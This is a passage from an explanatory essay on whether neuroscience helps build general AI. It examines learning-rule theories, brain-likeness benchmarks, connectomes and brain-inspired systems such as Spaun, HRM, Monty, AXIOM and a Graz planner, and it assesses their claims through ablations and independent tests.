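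They also describe a puzzle that matters more for design. In the standard trained networks that researchers have examined, units that respond in parallel bands do the path integration, and the networks can keep track of position without their grid-like units. The animal's circuit seems to use a different mechanism, so similar-looking units in a network and a brain don't necessarily work the same way.

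For a builder, the thousands of networks that tracked position without grid cells matter more, because they show that a machine doesn't need grid cells to know where it is. Grid cells might still be a good choice for a robot with few units and little power, because it would share some of an animal's limits.

### Rival theories of credit assignment

Grid cells concern one ability, but almost everything a general system learns depends on credit assignment, which means working out how much each unit contributed to an error. For a unit in a hidden layer (one between input and output), backpropagation does this by multiplying the output error by the strength of the unit's outgoing connection. If that connection has strength 0.5 and the output error is 2, the unit receives 0.5 × 2 = 1. The backward signal therefore has to use exactly the same strength as the forward one. Synapses generally carry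 signals one way, so the brain would need a separate return path, and nobody has found a mechanism that would keep the two paths perfectly matched.

**Feedback alignment** drops this requirement. It sends errors back through fixed random connections, and learning adjusts the forward connections to work with them. A simple example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input and correct output are both 1, both forward connections start at strength 0, and the random feedback connection has strength −0.5. The first forward connection changes by the error × the feedback strength × the input, and the second by the error × the hidden unit's activity.

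1. The error is 1. The first connection changes by 1 × −0.5 × 1, to −0.5. The second doesn't change, because the hidden unit was silent.
2. The hidden unit's activity is now −0.5, but the output is still 0, so the error is again 1. The first connection falls to −1 and the second to −0.5.
3. The output is now −1 × −0.5 = 0.5, and the error has halved.

The second connection has become negative, like the feedback, so the random signal now pushes the first connection in a useful direction.

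**Predictive coding** adjusts activity before it changes any connection. Suppose again that the input is 1, but both connections have strength 1 and the correct output is 3. Ordinary processing would give 1 at both the hidden unit and the output. During learning, the network holds the output at 3 and lets the hidden unit's activity *x* settle at the value that minimizes the total squared prediction error, (*x* − 1)² + (3 − *x*)². That value is 2, which leaves an error of 1 at each stage. Each connection then changes according to the error and activity at its own two ends, signals that a real synapse might have access to.

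Neither has matched backpropagation on large tasks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment on ImageNet, where it misclassified about 93% of photographs, compared with 71% for backpropagation in a network of the same kind. A variant that gives each feedback connection the correct sign, but not the correct strength, does much better and, according to Etter, approaches backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some cases.

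In a 2024 benchmark, Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding matched backpropagation on fairly small image networks but fell behind as the networks got deeper. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks more than 100 layers deep, though on simple image tasks. These advances are a long way from training a large language model, and Etter still calls backpropagation the state of the art.

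Neuroscientists cannot easily tell from recordings which method the brain uses. The theories are about how synapses change, but researchers can follow the activity of thousands of neurons and the strengths of far fewer synapses. The theories also overlap. Under some conditions, predictive coding makes nearly the same changes as backpropagation, so evidence for one is often evidence for the other.

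In a 2023 preprint from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, Valerio Francioni and colleagues trained mice to control a signal with a few of their own neurons, some of which raised the signal while others lowered it. Recordings from the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive inputs, showed that activity differed in opposite directions between the two groups, as expected if each neuron gets its own instructions. This counts against theories in which every neuron receives only one shared signal, such as a burst of dopamine. But several of the remaining theories use individual error signals, and the experiment doesn't show which of them is right.

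Researchers may be able to design better tests of which learning rule the brain uses. In 2020 Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained many artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules, including feedback alignment. A classifier could usually identify a network's rule from statistics of its units' activity over time, even with data from only some of the units. But the classifier only had to choose among four known rules, and the brain may use one that no one has proposed.

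Anatomists have supplied more detail than theorists can use. Etter describes a circuit in which one class of inhibitory cell normally keeps a neuron's outer dendrites quiet. When something important happens, another class can silence the first, which lets synapses change for a time. This describes when learning might happen, but not what error the neuron corrects. Etter also reports that artificial networks can follow the biological rule that a neuron either excites or inhibits its targets and still learn as efficiently as ordinary networks. Since the rule doesn't make learning more efficient, engineers would have no reason to adopt it.

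### Does better AI look more like a brain?

If the brain's methods are hard to observe directly, an engineer might look for the existing network that most resembles a brain and copy its design. This requires a measure of resemblance. The usual one, *linear predictivity*, works as follows:

1. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network.
2. For each neuron, they look for the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces the neuron's responses.
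3. They use that sum to predict responses to new images. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that it predicts.

Another method, *representational similarity analysis*, tests whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. It doesn't require fitting any weights.

For some years, networks that recognised objects better also resembled the brain more closely, so engineers seemed to be making networks more brain-like without trying to. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that this has ended. When networks were compared with recordings from a high-level visual area in monkeys, resemblance rose with accuracy on ImageNet up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the recordings, and then fell as accuracy improved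 further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, resembled the monkeys' brains no more closely than a small network from 2019.

Other studies find a plateau or a continued rise. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that as networks and data sets grow, their behaviour keeps getting more like that of primates, but their match to neural data levels off. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models and found that more accurate models generally matched brains better. The correlation was 0.53, which means accuracy accounts for only about 28% of the variation in how well the models matched brains (0.53²). The study also describes the relationship as logarithmic, so each further gain in performance brings a smaller gain in resemblance. All three studies find that resemblance no longer rises as fast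 as ability, but they differ on whether it is falling.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. Saxe and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that for most visual areas, a trained network predicted brain scans only 5 to 10% better than one with random weights. Training makes a useless network useful, so a score that training barely improves can't be very sensitive to what makes a network work.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest one explanation, that a network whose activity varies in many independent directions gives the fitting procedure more signals to use. They measure the effective number of directions as (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*², where each *λ* is the variation along one direction. Four directions with equal variation count as 4, while two with variations of 9 and 1 count as about 1.2. Studies of navigation in mice, vision in monkeys and hearing in people all found that scores rose with the logarithm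 of this number. A network could therefore score well because its activity is varied, whether or not it processes information as a brain does.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, from the family of predictive designs that LeCun proposed, scored highest overall, but in most brain areas several very different models were effectively tied with the best. On linear predictivity, the best models matched one person's brain about as well as another person's brain did, or better, so they would pass the NeuroAI Turing Test of Feather and colleagues on that measure.

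Höfling and colleagues then set a harder test, in which a model of one visual area should reproduce that area's whole pattern of similarity to other visual areas. This pattern is very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reports a similar result for language. Some apparent matches passed individual tests, but none passed all the controls.

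The argument continued in August 2026 at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN). Organisers from both sides opened a joint project on whether NeuroAI has the right methods for understanding mind and brain, according to CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026). They included Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who has long argued that prediction scores can't replace controlled experiments, and Martin Schrimpf, who helped create Brain-Score, the best-known set of these benchmarks. MIT's *Brain-Score* page lists a CCN paper by Marin Dujmović and colleagues on *Gestalt* perception, the way people see separate parts as a whole. According to the paper's title, networks that do well on one of Brain-Score's tests of this ability don't process images in a human-like way.

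Defenders of the scores can point to practical results. Seminar slides from EPFL (2025), the Swiss university where Schrimpf works, describe particular networks as the best available predictors of brain activity. Researchers have used a language model to choose sentences that raise or lower activity in people's language areas. Controlling brain activity this way is a harder test than fitting existing data, and it could help with implants that restore sight. But a computer can forecast the weather well without working like the atmosphere, and Höfling and colleagues similarly distinguish a useful predictive tool from a model of how the brain computes.

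An engineer can do very little with either kind of score. Linsley and colleagues found that, among the more accurate networks they tested, no design choice, including the architecture, the number of layers and the training data, explained why some matched the brain better than others. However, networks trained to rely on the parts of images that people had marked as most useful for recognising objects matched the monkeys' neurons better and responded to adversarial examples more as people do. Engineers can use that method now, although the guidance comes from human judgements and not from recordings of the brain.

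### Wiring diagrams

The fruit fly's connectome shows how many synapses join each pair of neurons. Researchers can also predict which chemical most neurons release, and so whether those neurons excite or inhibit their targets. A modeller still has to fill in how strong each synapse is and how readily each neuron responds.

In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system with a network of 64 cell types, connected as they are in the fly. They trained it to detect motion, using backpropagation to find the values that the connectome, the map of those connections, didn't provide. After training, its units behaved consistently with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. The connectome supplied the architecture, but the researchers had to choose the objective and the training videos, and they took the learning rule from AI.

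MICrONS published the main mouse data in 2025. The data cover about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with recordings from about 75,000 of the neurons as the mouse watched videos. Neurons that responded to similar things connected to each other more often than chance would predict. That is a rule about architecture, but the data come from only about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and show little about how vision connects to planning or action.

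Monaco and colleagues doubt that wiring can determine function even in principle. A brain sleeps, wakes and concentrates without being rewired, so the same wiring has to be compatible with many kinds of activity. Synaptic strengths also fluctuate constantly, which makes any single measurement hard to interpret.

Buonomano points out in The Transmitter that knowing ChatGPT's weights hasn't explained how it works, which suggests that even complete data about the brain might not be enough. Engineers can also record every unit of a language model and rerun any computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this access to trace the steps by which one of their models produced its answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even this partial understanding required new methods as well as the data.

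The best reply is that wiring and activity together can rule out much more than either can alone. Suppose a neuron's response is *g* × *n* × *x*, where *x* is the input, *n* is the number of synapses and *g* is how readily the neuron responds. A connectome might show that *n* is 10, but *g* could still have any value. One recording in which an input of 1 produces a response of 20 shows that *g* is 2. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in simulated networks, where they knew the connections but not the properties of the neurons. The connections alone often didn't determine the activity, but adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest.

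Theory and experiment together have already settled one question. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that animals keep track of the direction they are facing with a ring of neurons, in which a bump of activity moves around as the animal turns. Other neurons, each tuned to a heading and a direction of turn, would push the bump along. Dorrell and Whittington describe how experiments, most clearly in the fruit fly, confirmed this circuit. The theorists had the idea decades before the fly's connectome existed. An engineer who wants a robot to track its heading can add the angle of each turn to the previous heading.

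## Systems built from theories of the brain

Some researchers build systems from a theory of how the whole brain works, or at least the whole cortex, rather than from separate findings. This tests the theory's value to engineers more directly than recordings or wiring diagrams do, because the system either does the task or doesn't. But a system can succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory. To check, researchers have to remove the part that came from the brain and see whether the system does worse.

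### Spaun

In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo described Spaun in *Science*, a model of about 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, grouped to represent parts of the brain such as the visual cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. Spaun takes 28×28-pixel images as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks, including copying handwritten digits, remembering lists, counting, choosing between gambles and completing number patterns. An experimenter switches tasks by showing it a short code, without changing the model.

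Eliasmith's theory is that the brain compresses what it perceives into *semantic pointers*, lists of numbers that it can combine, store and later unpack. Spaun remembers a list of digits roughly as follows:

1. The visual areas compress the image of each digit into a pointer.
2. Spaun combines this pointer with another one that stands for the digit's position in the list, and adds the result to working memory.
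3. The basal ganglia compare the contents of memory with a set of rules and select the action whose rule fits best.
4. When it is time to answer, Spaun unpacks each digit in turn, and the motor areas convert it into movements of the arm.

For pointers of only two numbers, the combining operation turns (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) into (*ac* + *bd*, *ad* + *bc*). If (1, 2) stands for the digit seven and (3, 1) for the first position, "seven comes first" becomes (5, 7). Spaun's pointers have hundreds of numbers, and a similar operation approximately recovers the digit from the result. The computer scientist Tony Plate developed this method in the 1990s to let neural networks represent structured information, and he didn't derive it from recordings of neurons.

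Spaun recognised about 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. Like people, it remembered the start and end of a list better than the middle. Simulating one second took about two and a half hours of computing.

The researchers built in most of what Spaun could do. They trained the visual areas on images beforehand, and Spaun learned from reward during the gambling task. For nearly everything else, they chose what each group of neurons should compute and calculated the connection strengths needed to compute it. They also wrote the rules for each task, so Spaun couldn't learn a ninth task by practising. A 2018 successor with about 6.6 million neurons could follow instructions for some new tasks, but only by combining operations its designers had supplied.

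Spaun is good evidence that one set of brain-like parts can switch between very different tasks. It doesn't show how a system could acquire such abilities, which is the hardest part of designing AGI. An engineer who only wanted the eight tasks done could also run the same equations without simulating any neurons.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Eliasmith's team built Spaun to explain the brain, so it would be unfair to judge it only as engineering. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the company Sapient Intelligence, made an engineering claim. It presented a "brain-inspired architecture" that solved hard puzzles with only 27 million parameters, after training on about 1,000 examples.

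The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is based on the idea from neuroscience that higher areas of the cortex change slowly and guide faster areas below them. It has two recurrent modules. The fast module takes several steps on the details of a problem, then the slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. After a few of these cycles, an *outer loop* feeds the result back in, so the model can improve its answer over several passes.

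The model's best-known test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), probe reasoning about objects, geometry, numbers and patterns. HRM's developers reported a score of about 40% on the public puzzles, compared with about 35% for o3-mini, a much larger OpenAI model of the time. They also reported a resemblance to the brain. By the measure of effective directions described earlier, activity varied in about 90 directions in the slow module and about 30 in the fast one. This ratio of about 3 was close to the ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex.

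In August 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published its own analysis. On puzzles that the developers hadn't seen, HRM scored 32%, which was lower than the public score but still impressive for its size. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%. ARC Prize then changed one thing at a time:

- **The hierarchy.** An ordinary transformer of similar size replaced the two modules. Without any special tuning, it came within about 5 percentage points of HRM.
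- **The outer loop.** Letting the model refine its answer once, instead of not at all, added 13 points.
- **The training puzzles.** HRM trains on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. When it trained on those alone, without the other puzzles, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41%.
- **The number of variants.** The developers made about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. About 300 copies worked nearly as well.

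The developers had emphasised the hierarchy more than any other feature, but it contributed little. The third result also shows that HRM had mostly learned to solve particular puzzles. It identifies each puzzle by a label that it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new one without retraining.

Engineers needed no new fact about the brain to try HRM's outer loop or its recurrence, since they had already built models that refine their own output and had used recurrent networks for decades. The developers might argue that the outer loop is brain-like too, and they did connect it to rhythms that may control when the brain learns. The brain is certainly recurrent, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes later analyses as tracing HRM's gains to recurrence more than to hierarchy.

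In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified HRM further with the Tiny Recursive Model. She found HRM's biological justification unhelpful and instead described one of its two modules as storing the current answer and the other as storing working notes. Someone solving a sudoku similarly pencils in possibilities, fills in a few squares and then looks again. She used a single small network, with about 7 million parameters, for both jobs. It scored about 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize later measured 40% on the hidden ones.

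Two HRM features with a biological rationale made the Tiny Recursive Model worse, at least on the difficult sudokus she used for her ablations. The model solved 87% of the puzzles, but 82% when it had two separate networks, as HRM does. HRM also applies backpropagation only to the last step of its loops, a shortcut that its developers defended partly on biological grounds. Restoring that shortcut cut the new model's score to 57%.

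ARC Prize's analysis shows how to test a claim of brain inspiration. ARC Prize used problems that the developers hadn't seen, replaced the brain-inspired part with an ordinary one of about the same size, and varied the rest of the system to find out what did matter. Few systems built from theories of the brain have been tested in all these ways. The results don't show that hierarchy is useless in brains, or that it would be useless in a larger machine.

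### Monty and the Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory starts from Mountcastle's observation that the cortex looks similar throughout. According to Hawkins, each cortical column (a narrow cylinder of cells running through the cortex) is a complete learning system. It builds models of whole objects by tracking where its sensor is on the object, using cells similar to grid cells. Thousands of columns model the same object at once and vote on what it is.

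Monty is the first system to implement this theory, and takes its name from Mountcastle. A *sensor module* looks at one small patch of an object through a depth camera. It works out the patch's position, the direction its surface faces, how it curves and what colour it is. A *learning module*, which plays the role of a column, does the rest:

1. During learning, it stores each observation at the matching point in a three-dimensional coordinate system that belongs to the object.
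2. When it meets an unknown object, it lists every stored object, orientation and location that fits the first observation.
3. The sensor moves. The module shifts each hypothetical location by the same movement and looks up what should be there.
4. Hypotheses gain evidence when the prediction fits and lose it when the shape is wrong. A wrong colour doesn't count against a hypothesis.
5. The module settles on an answer when one hypothesis is far enough ahead.

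For example, a curved red wall could belong to a mug or a can, so both might gain a point. If the sensor then moves sideways and finds a handle where the mug should have one, the mug rises to two points and the can falls back to zero. Monty can also move its sensor to the place where its two leading hypotheses differ most.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Its accuracy fell slowly as they made the task harder:

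| Condition | Objects identified | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty also learned quickly. After a single view of each object, it identified about half of the objects from new angles, whereas a vision transformer trained from scratch managed about 30%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images could match Monty at naming objects but was much worse at judging their orientation. Monty also learned the 77 objects one after another with little forgetting, while the transformer lost most of what it had learned. Continual learning of this kind is one of the abilities that supporters of NeuroAI say current AI lacks.

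Some of these comparisons favour Monty. Leadholm and colleagues calculate that it needed about 528 million times less computation to train than the pre-trained transformer. But that figure includes the computation the transformer used to learn about thousands of other categories, and it could use that knowledge for many other tasks. Both systems received depth information, but Monty's designers also gave it the geometry of rotation and movement, which the transformer had to learn from pictures.

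Storing a separate model for each object also makes forgetting unlikely almost by design, because adding a new model leaves the old ones unchanged. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier model with a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting, and that Monty ended up with about 4 million parameters to the transformer's 86 million. However, they acknowledge that the computation Monty needs to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. With 77,000 objects, it would need about a thousand times as much computation as with 77, unless it learned to share parts between models.

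It is harder to say how much of Monty's design comes from the brain. The theory determined its modular structure and the rule that every observation has a place in an object's own coordinates. But Monty has no simulated neurons or grid cells, and it calculates with ordinary coordinates and rotation matrices. Leadholm and colleagues compare its method to particle filters, which robots use to track many guesses about their position and drop those that don't fit their observations. In 2014 Björn Browatzki and colleagues used a particle filter to let a humanoid robot recognise objects in its hand. Roboticists had therefore developed a closely related method independently of the theory, though without Monty's separate modules or voting.

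One experiment comes close to an ablation of the theory's most distinctive claim, that columns vote. Adding more learning modules reduced the number of steps Monty needed, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Voting is thus useful for speed, at least on this task, while a single module's modelling accounts for most of Monty's success. The ability to choose informative movements also helped slightly, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

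These results come from Monty's developers, who have released their code so outsiders can check the findings. Monty is also far from a general system. In these tests it saw one object at a time and was told each object's name and orientation while it learned. It didn't deal with moving objects or change its surroundings. Hawkins's theory extends the same mechanism to abstract ideas such as mathematics and society, but recognising physical objects provides no evidence for that. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), which sets out the plan behind Monty, describes it as "a simple, first-generation implementation" of principles meant to apply at any level of abstraction.

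### Active inference and AXIOM

Hawkins's theory is about the cortex, whereas the *free-energy principle* of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, is meant to apply to every living thing. An organism survives only if it stays within a narrow range of conditions. A fish has to stay in water, for example, so being in air is a very improbable state for a fish. Friston argues that organisms therefore act as if they were minimising surprise, which here means avoiding observations that are improbable for their kind.

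Surprise is difficult to calculate, because it depends on every possible cause of an observation. *Free energy* is a quantity that can never be lower than surprise and is easier to work with:

*F* = Σ *q*(*s*) ln[*q*(*s*) / *p*(*s*, *o*)]

Here *o* is the observation, and the sum runs over the states *s* of the world that might have caused it. *q*(*s*) is the organism's current belief in each state, and *p*(*s*, *o*) is the probability its *generative model* assigns to each combination of state and observation.

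Suppose you hear tapping on the roof. You had thought there was a 25% chance of rain, and tapping has a 90% chance if it is raining and a 10% chance if it isn't. If your belief in rain stays at 25%, the free energy is about 1.75. If you raise it to 75%, the probability given by Bayes' rule, the free energy falls to its minimum of about 1.20.

*Active inference* applies the same idea to action. The agent scores each plan by how likely it is to produce observations the agent prefers, and by how much the agent would learn from it. If two explanations of what a button does are equally likely, and pressing it would show which is right, the first press gives ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information and a second gives none. Such an agent seeks information until it understands its surroundings, which avoids the problem of a system that keeps looking for patterns in clouds forever.

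The theory specifies more of an agent's design than most theories do. It provides an objective, a way to learn and a rule for selecting actions. But the builder must supply the generative model, and without one the quantity to be minimised is undefined. An agent with a poor model of the world will behave poorly even if it follows the principle exactly.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a system that plays simple video games by active inference. VERSES, which sells products based on the theory and has employed Friston as chief scientist, developed the system. AXIOM's generative model has three main parts. One groups the pixels on the screen into objects and adds a new object when something appears that the existing ones don't explain. Another learns a set of typical movements, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. The third learns how objects affect one another, and how the player's actions and the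 rewards depend on them. AXIOM updates the model after every frame without backpropagation, then predicts the results of different plans and picks the one with the best score.

To test AXIOM, the company created Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games, and gave agents only 10,000 steps to learn each one. The company reported that AXIOM did at least as well as two strong deep reinforcement learning systems, including DreamerV3, which has hundreds of times as many parameters. Such systems often train for millions of steps, so learning a game in 10,000 is impressive.

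However, VERSES designed the games as well as AXIOM. The games consist of simple coloured objects that move in regular ways. AXIOM has these assumptions built in, whereas DreamerV3 has to learn from the pixels that there are objects at all. An independent group could make the comparison fairer by giving DreamerV3 the same list of objects that AXIOM extracts, and by testing both on games VERSES didn't choose, such as those in ARC-AGI-3. VERSES produced the published scores itself, so they deserve less weight than ARC Prize's results for HRM.

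Even if AXIOM did well on outside tests, its assumptions about objects might explain much of that success. Those assumptions come mainly from research on infants, who seem to expect objects to hold together and move smoothly. That research is psychology, and whether it also counts as neuroscience depends on the definition. AXIOM's statistical methods aren't distinctive, since engineers often use free energy with its sign reversed, called the *evidence lower bound*, to train networks that have nothing to do with active inference.

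### A planner with a sense of direction

The most recent of these systems comes from Wolfgang Maass's group at Graz University of Technology. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three ideas from neuroscience: that the brain arranges what it knows in *cognitive maps*, uses randomness to imagine possible futures, and builds new plans from familiar parts.

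Their planner first explores a problem and learns to represent each state as a point in a space with many dimensions and each action as a movement in that space. It learns by predicting the next state, changing each connection according to signals available at its two ends. It also learns to run the map backwards, from a desired change to the actions that tend to produce it. The planner then works as follows:

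1. It subtracts the current state from the goal, which gives a direction.
2. It scores each action by how far it leads in that direction, and adds some random noise.
3. It multiplies the score by 0 if the action isn't possible and by 1 if it is.
4. It imagines taking the action with the highest score, predicts the new state and repeats the process from there.

Suppose the goal on a flat map is three steps to the right and one step up. Without noise, the scores are 3 for right, 1 for up, −3 for left and −1 for down, so the planner goes right. If a wall blocks the step to the right, the score for right becomes 0 and the planner goes up instead. A new goal changes the direction but not the map, so the planner doesn't have to learn again, whereas most reinforcement learning systems do.

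The noise makes each imagined route slightly different, so the planner can produce many and pick the best. In a simulated room, the routes resembled those that researchers have decoded from the hippocampus of resting rats, including detours around new barriers. Stoeckl, Yang and Maass had described an earlier version without noise in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, and found that it planned almost as well as the best AI planning algorithms.

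Lin and colleagues then tested the planner on abstract networks of 32 to 160 points, where it had to find the five shortest routes between two points. Three standard search algorithms always found the best routes. The planner's routes were close to the best in small networks and slightly worse in large ones, but it considered far fewer points than the algorithms before proposing its first route. That count excludes the exploration the planner needed to learn the map, which the search algorithms could skip. The planner therefore saves work mainly when it has to plan many times in the same surroundings.

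In the most demanding test, taken from a study of human brain activity, the planner had to find a way to completely take apart a silhouette made of small blocks. After training on five-block silhouettes, it solved nearly all of a set of new eight-block ones. With each method limited to fewer than 20 attempts, the planner did much better than a reinforcement learning system and a standard planning method.

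The part borrowed from brain theory contributed less here than the paper's title suggests. For the silhouettes, the researchers used the picture itself, with one dimension for each of its 100 pixels, instead of having the planner learn a map of states. They also gave the planner direct information at every step about which blocks it could remove, and added their own rule favouring pixels that stick out. The rule is sensible, because fewer blocks can cover a protruding corner. According to Lin and colleagues, the planner performs decently without the rule and substantially better with it. A clean ablation would report both scores alongside those of rival methods with and without the rule.

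Still, the work arguably took something specific from neuroscience. The idea of using a cognitive map as a compass determined how the planner selects actions, a design question on which brain research has offered builders little. However, the paper cites a recent reinforcement learning method that also learns representations of states and chooses actions by comparing them with a goal, so engineers may have been close to the same idea. Always heading towards the goal also has a weakness. To get out of a U-shaped dead end, the planner has to move away from the goal, which it can do only with more noise, and that makes its plans less reliable.

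Graz University of Technology (2026) announced that the system uses significantly less energy than language models or multi-layer networks. The paper supports this with an argument about which kinds of chip could run the planner, but doesn't report any energy measurements. A comparison with a language model would mean little, since the planner can't read or write. The university adds that the approach isn't meant to rival language models, and suggests it could be used in robots and other devices with limited power.

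### Simulating the brain in detail

Two much larger projects, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project, were not mainly attempts to design intelligence, though they are sometimes cited as failures of the brain-based route to AI. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. In 2015 his team published a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The simulated tissue produced realistic electrical activity, but nobody had given it anything to learn. Markram also helped to launch the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, cost about €600 million and was supposed to lead to a simulation of the whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims, and it later moved towards shared data, software and brain-like computers. The two projects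 show that money and detail aren't enough to produce intelligent behaviour, but they are weak evidence of what the same money could have done for a project like Monty.

### Were these systems just short of money?

Supporters of brain-based AI point out that Monty and the Graz planner come from small teams, while companies spend billions of dollars on language models. The history of convolutional networks gives this defence some support, since they became successful only when engineers had enough data and computing power. The results of their forerunner, the neocognitron, in 1985 did not show how well the design would later work.

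Hardware adds to the imbalance. The graphics chips that run most AI are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits transformers but is a poor fit for networks of spiking neurons, where most cells are silent at any moment. Spaun ran so slowly partly because it had to simulate spiking neurons on conventional computers. Methods that now look inefficient might have had an easier start if chips had developed differently.

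But large budgets usually came after a method's first success. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards. The first large transformer was trained for three and a half days on eight chips in 2017 and beat the best translation systems of the time. A university laboratory could have paid for either. Lack of money explains why nobody has built an enormous version of Monty, but it doesn't explain as well why no brain-based system has had a comparable success on a small budget, on a task that other researchers cared about.

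The Tiny Recursive Model, which has no biological rationale, did better than HRM on the same puzzles with about a quarter of the parameters. Both models were small and used little computing power, so unequal funding can't explain the result.

A single comparison can't settle the question for other theories, and some brain-based methods may help only at a larger size. Developers could start to check this without a large company's budget by running the same system at several sizes and measuring how fast it improves. For example, Monty could learn 77, 770 and 7,700 objects alongside an ordinary network with the same computing power. If Monty's lead grew with each step, the case for building a much larger version would be strong.
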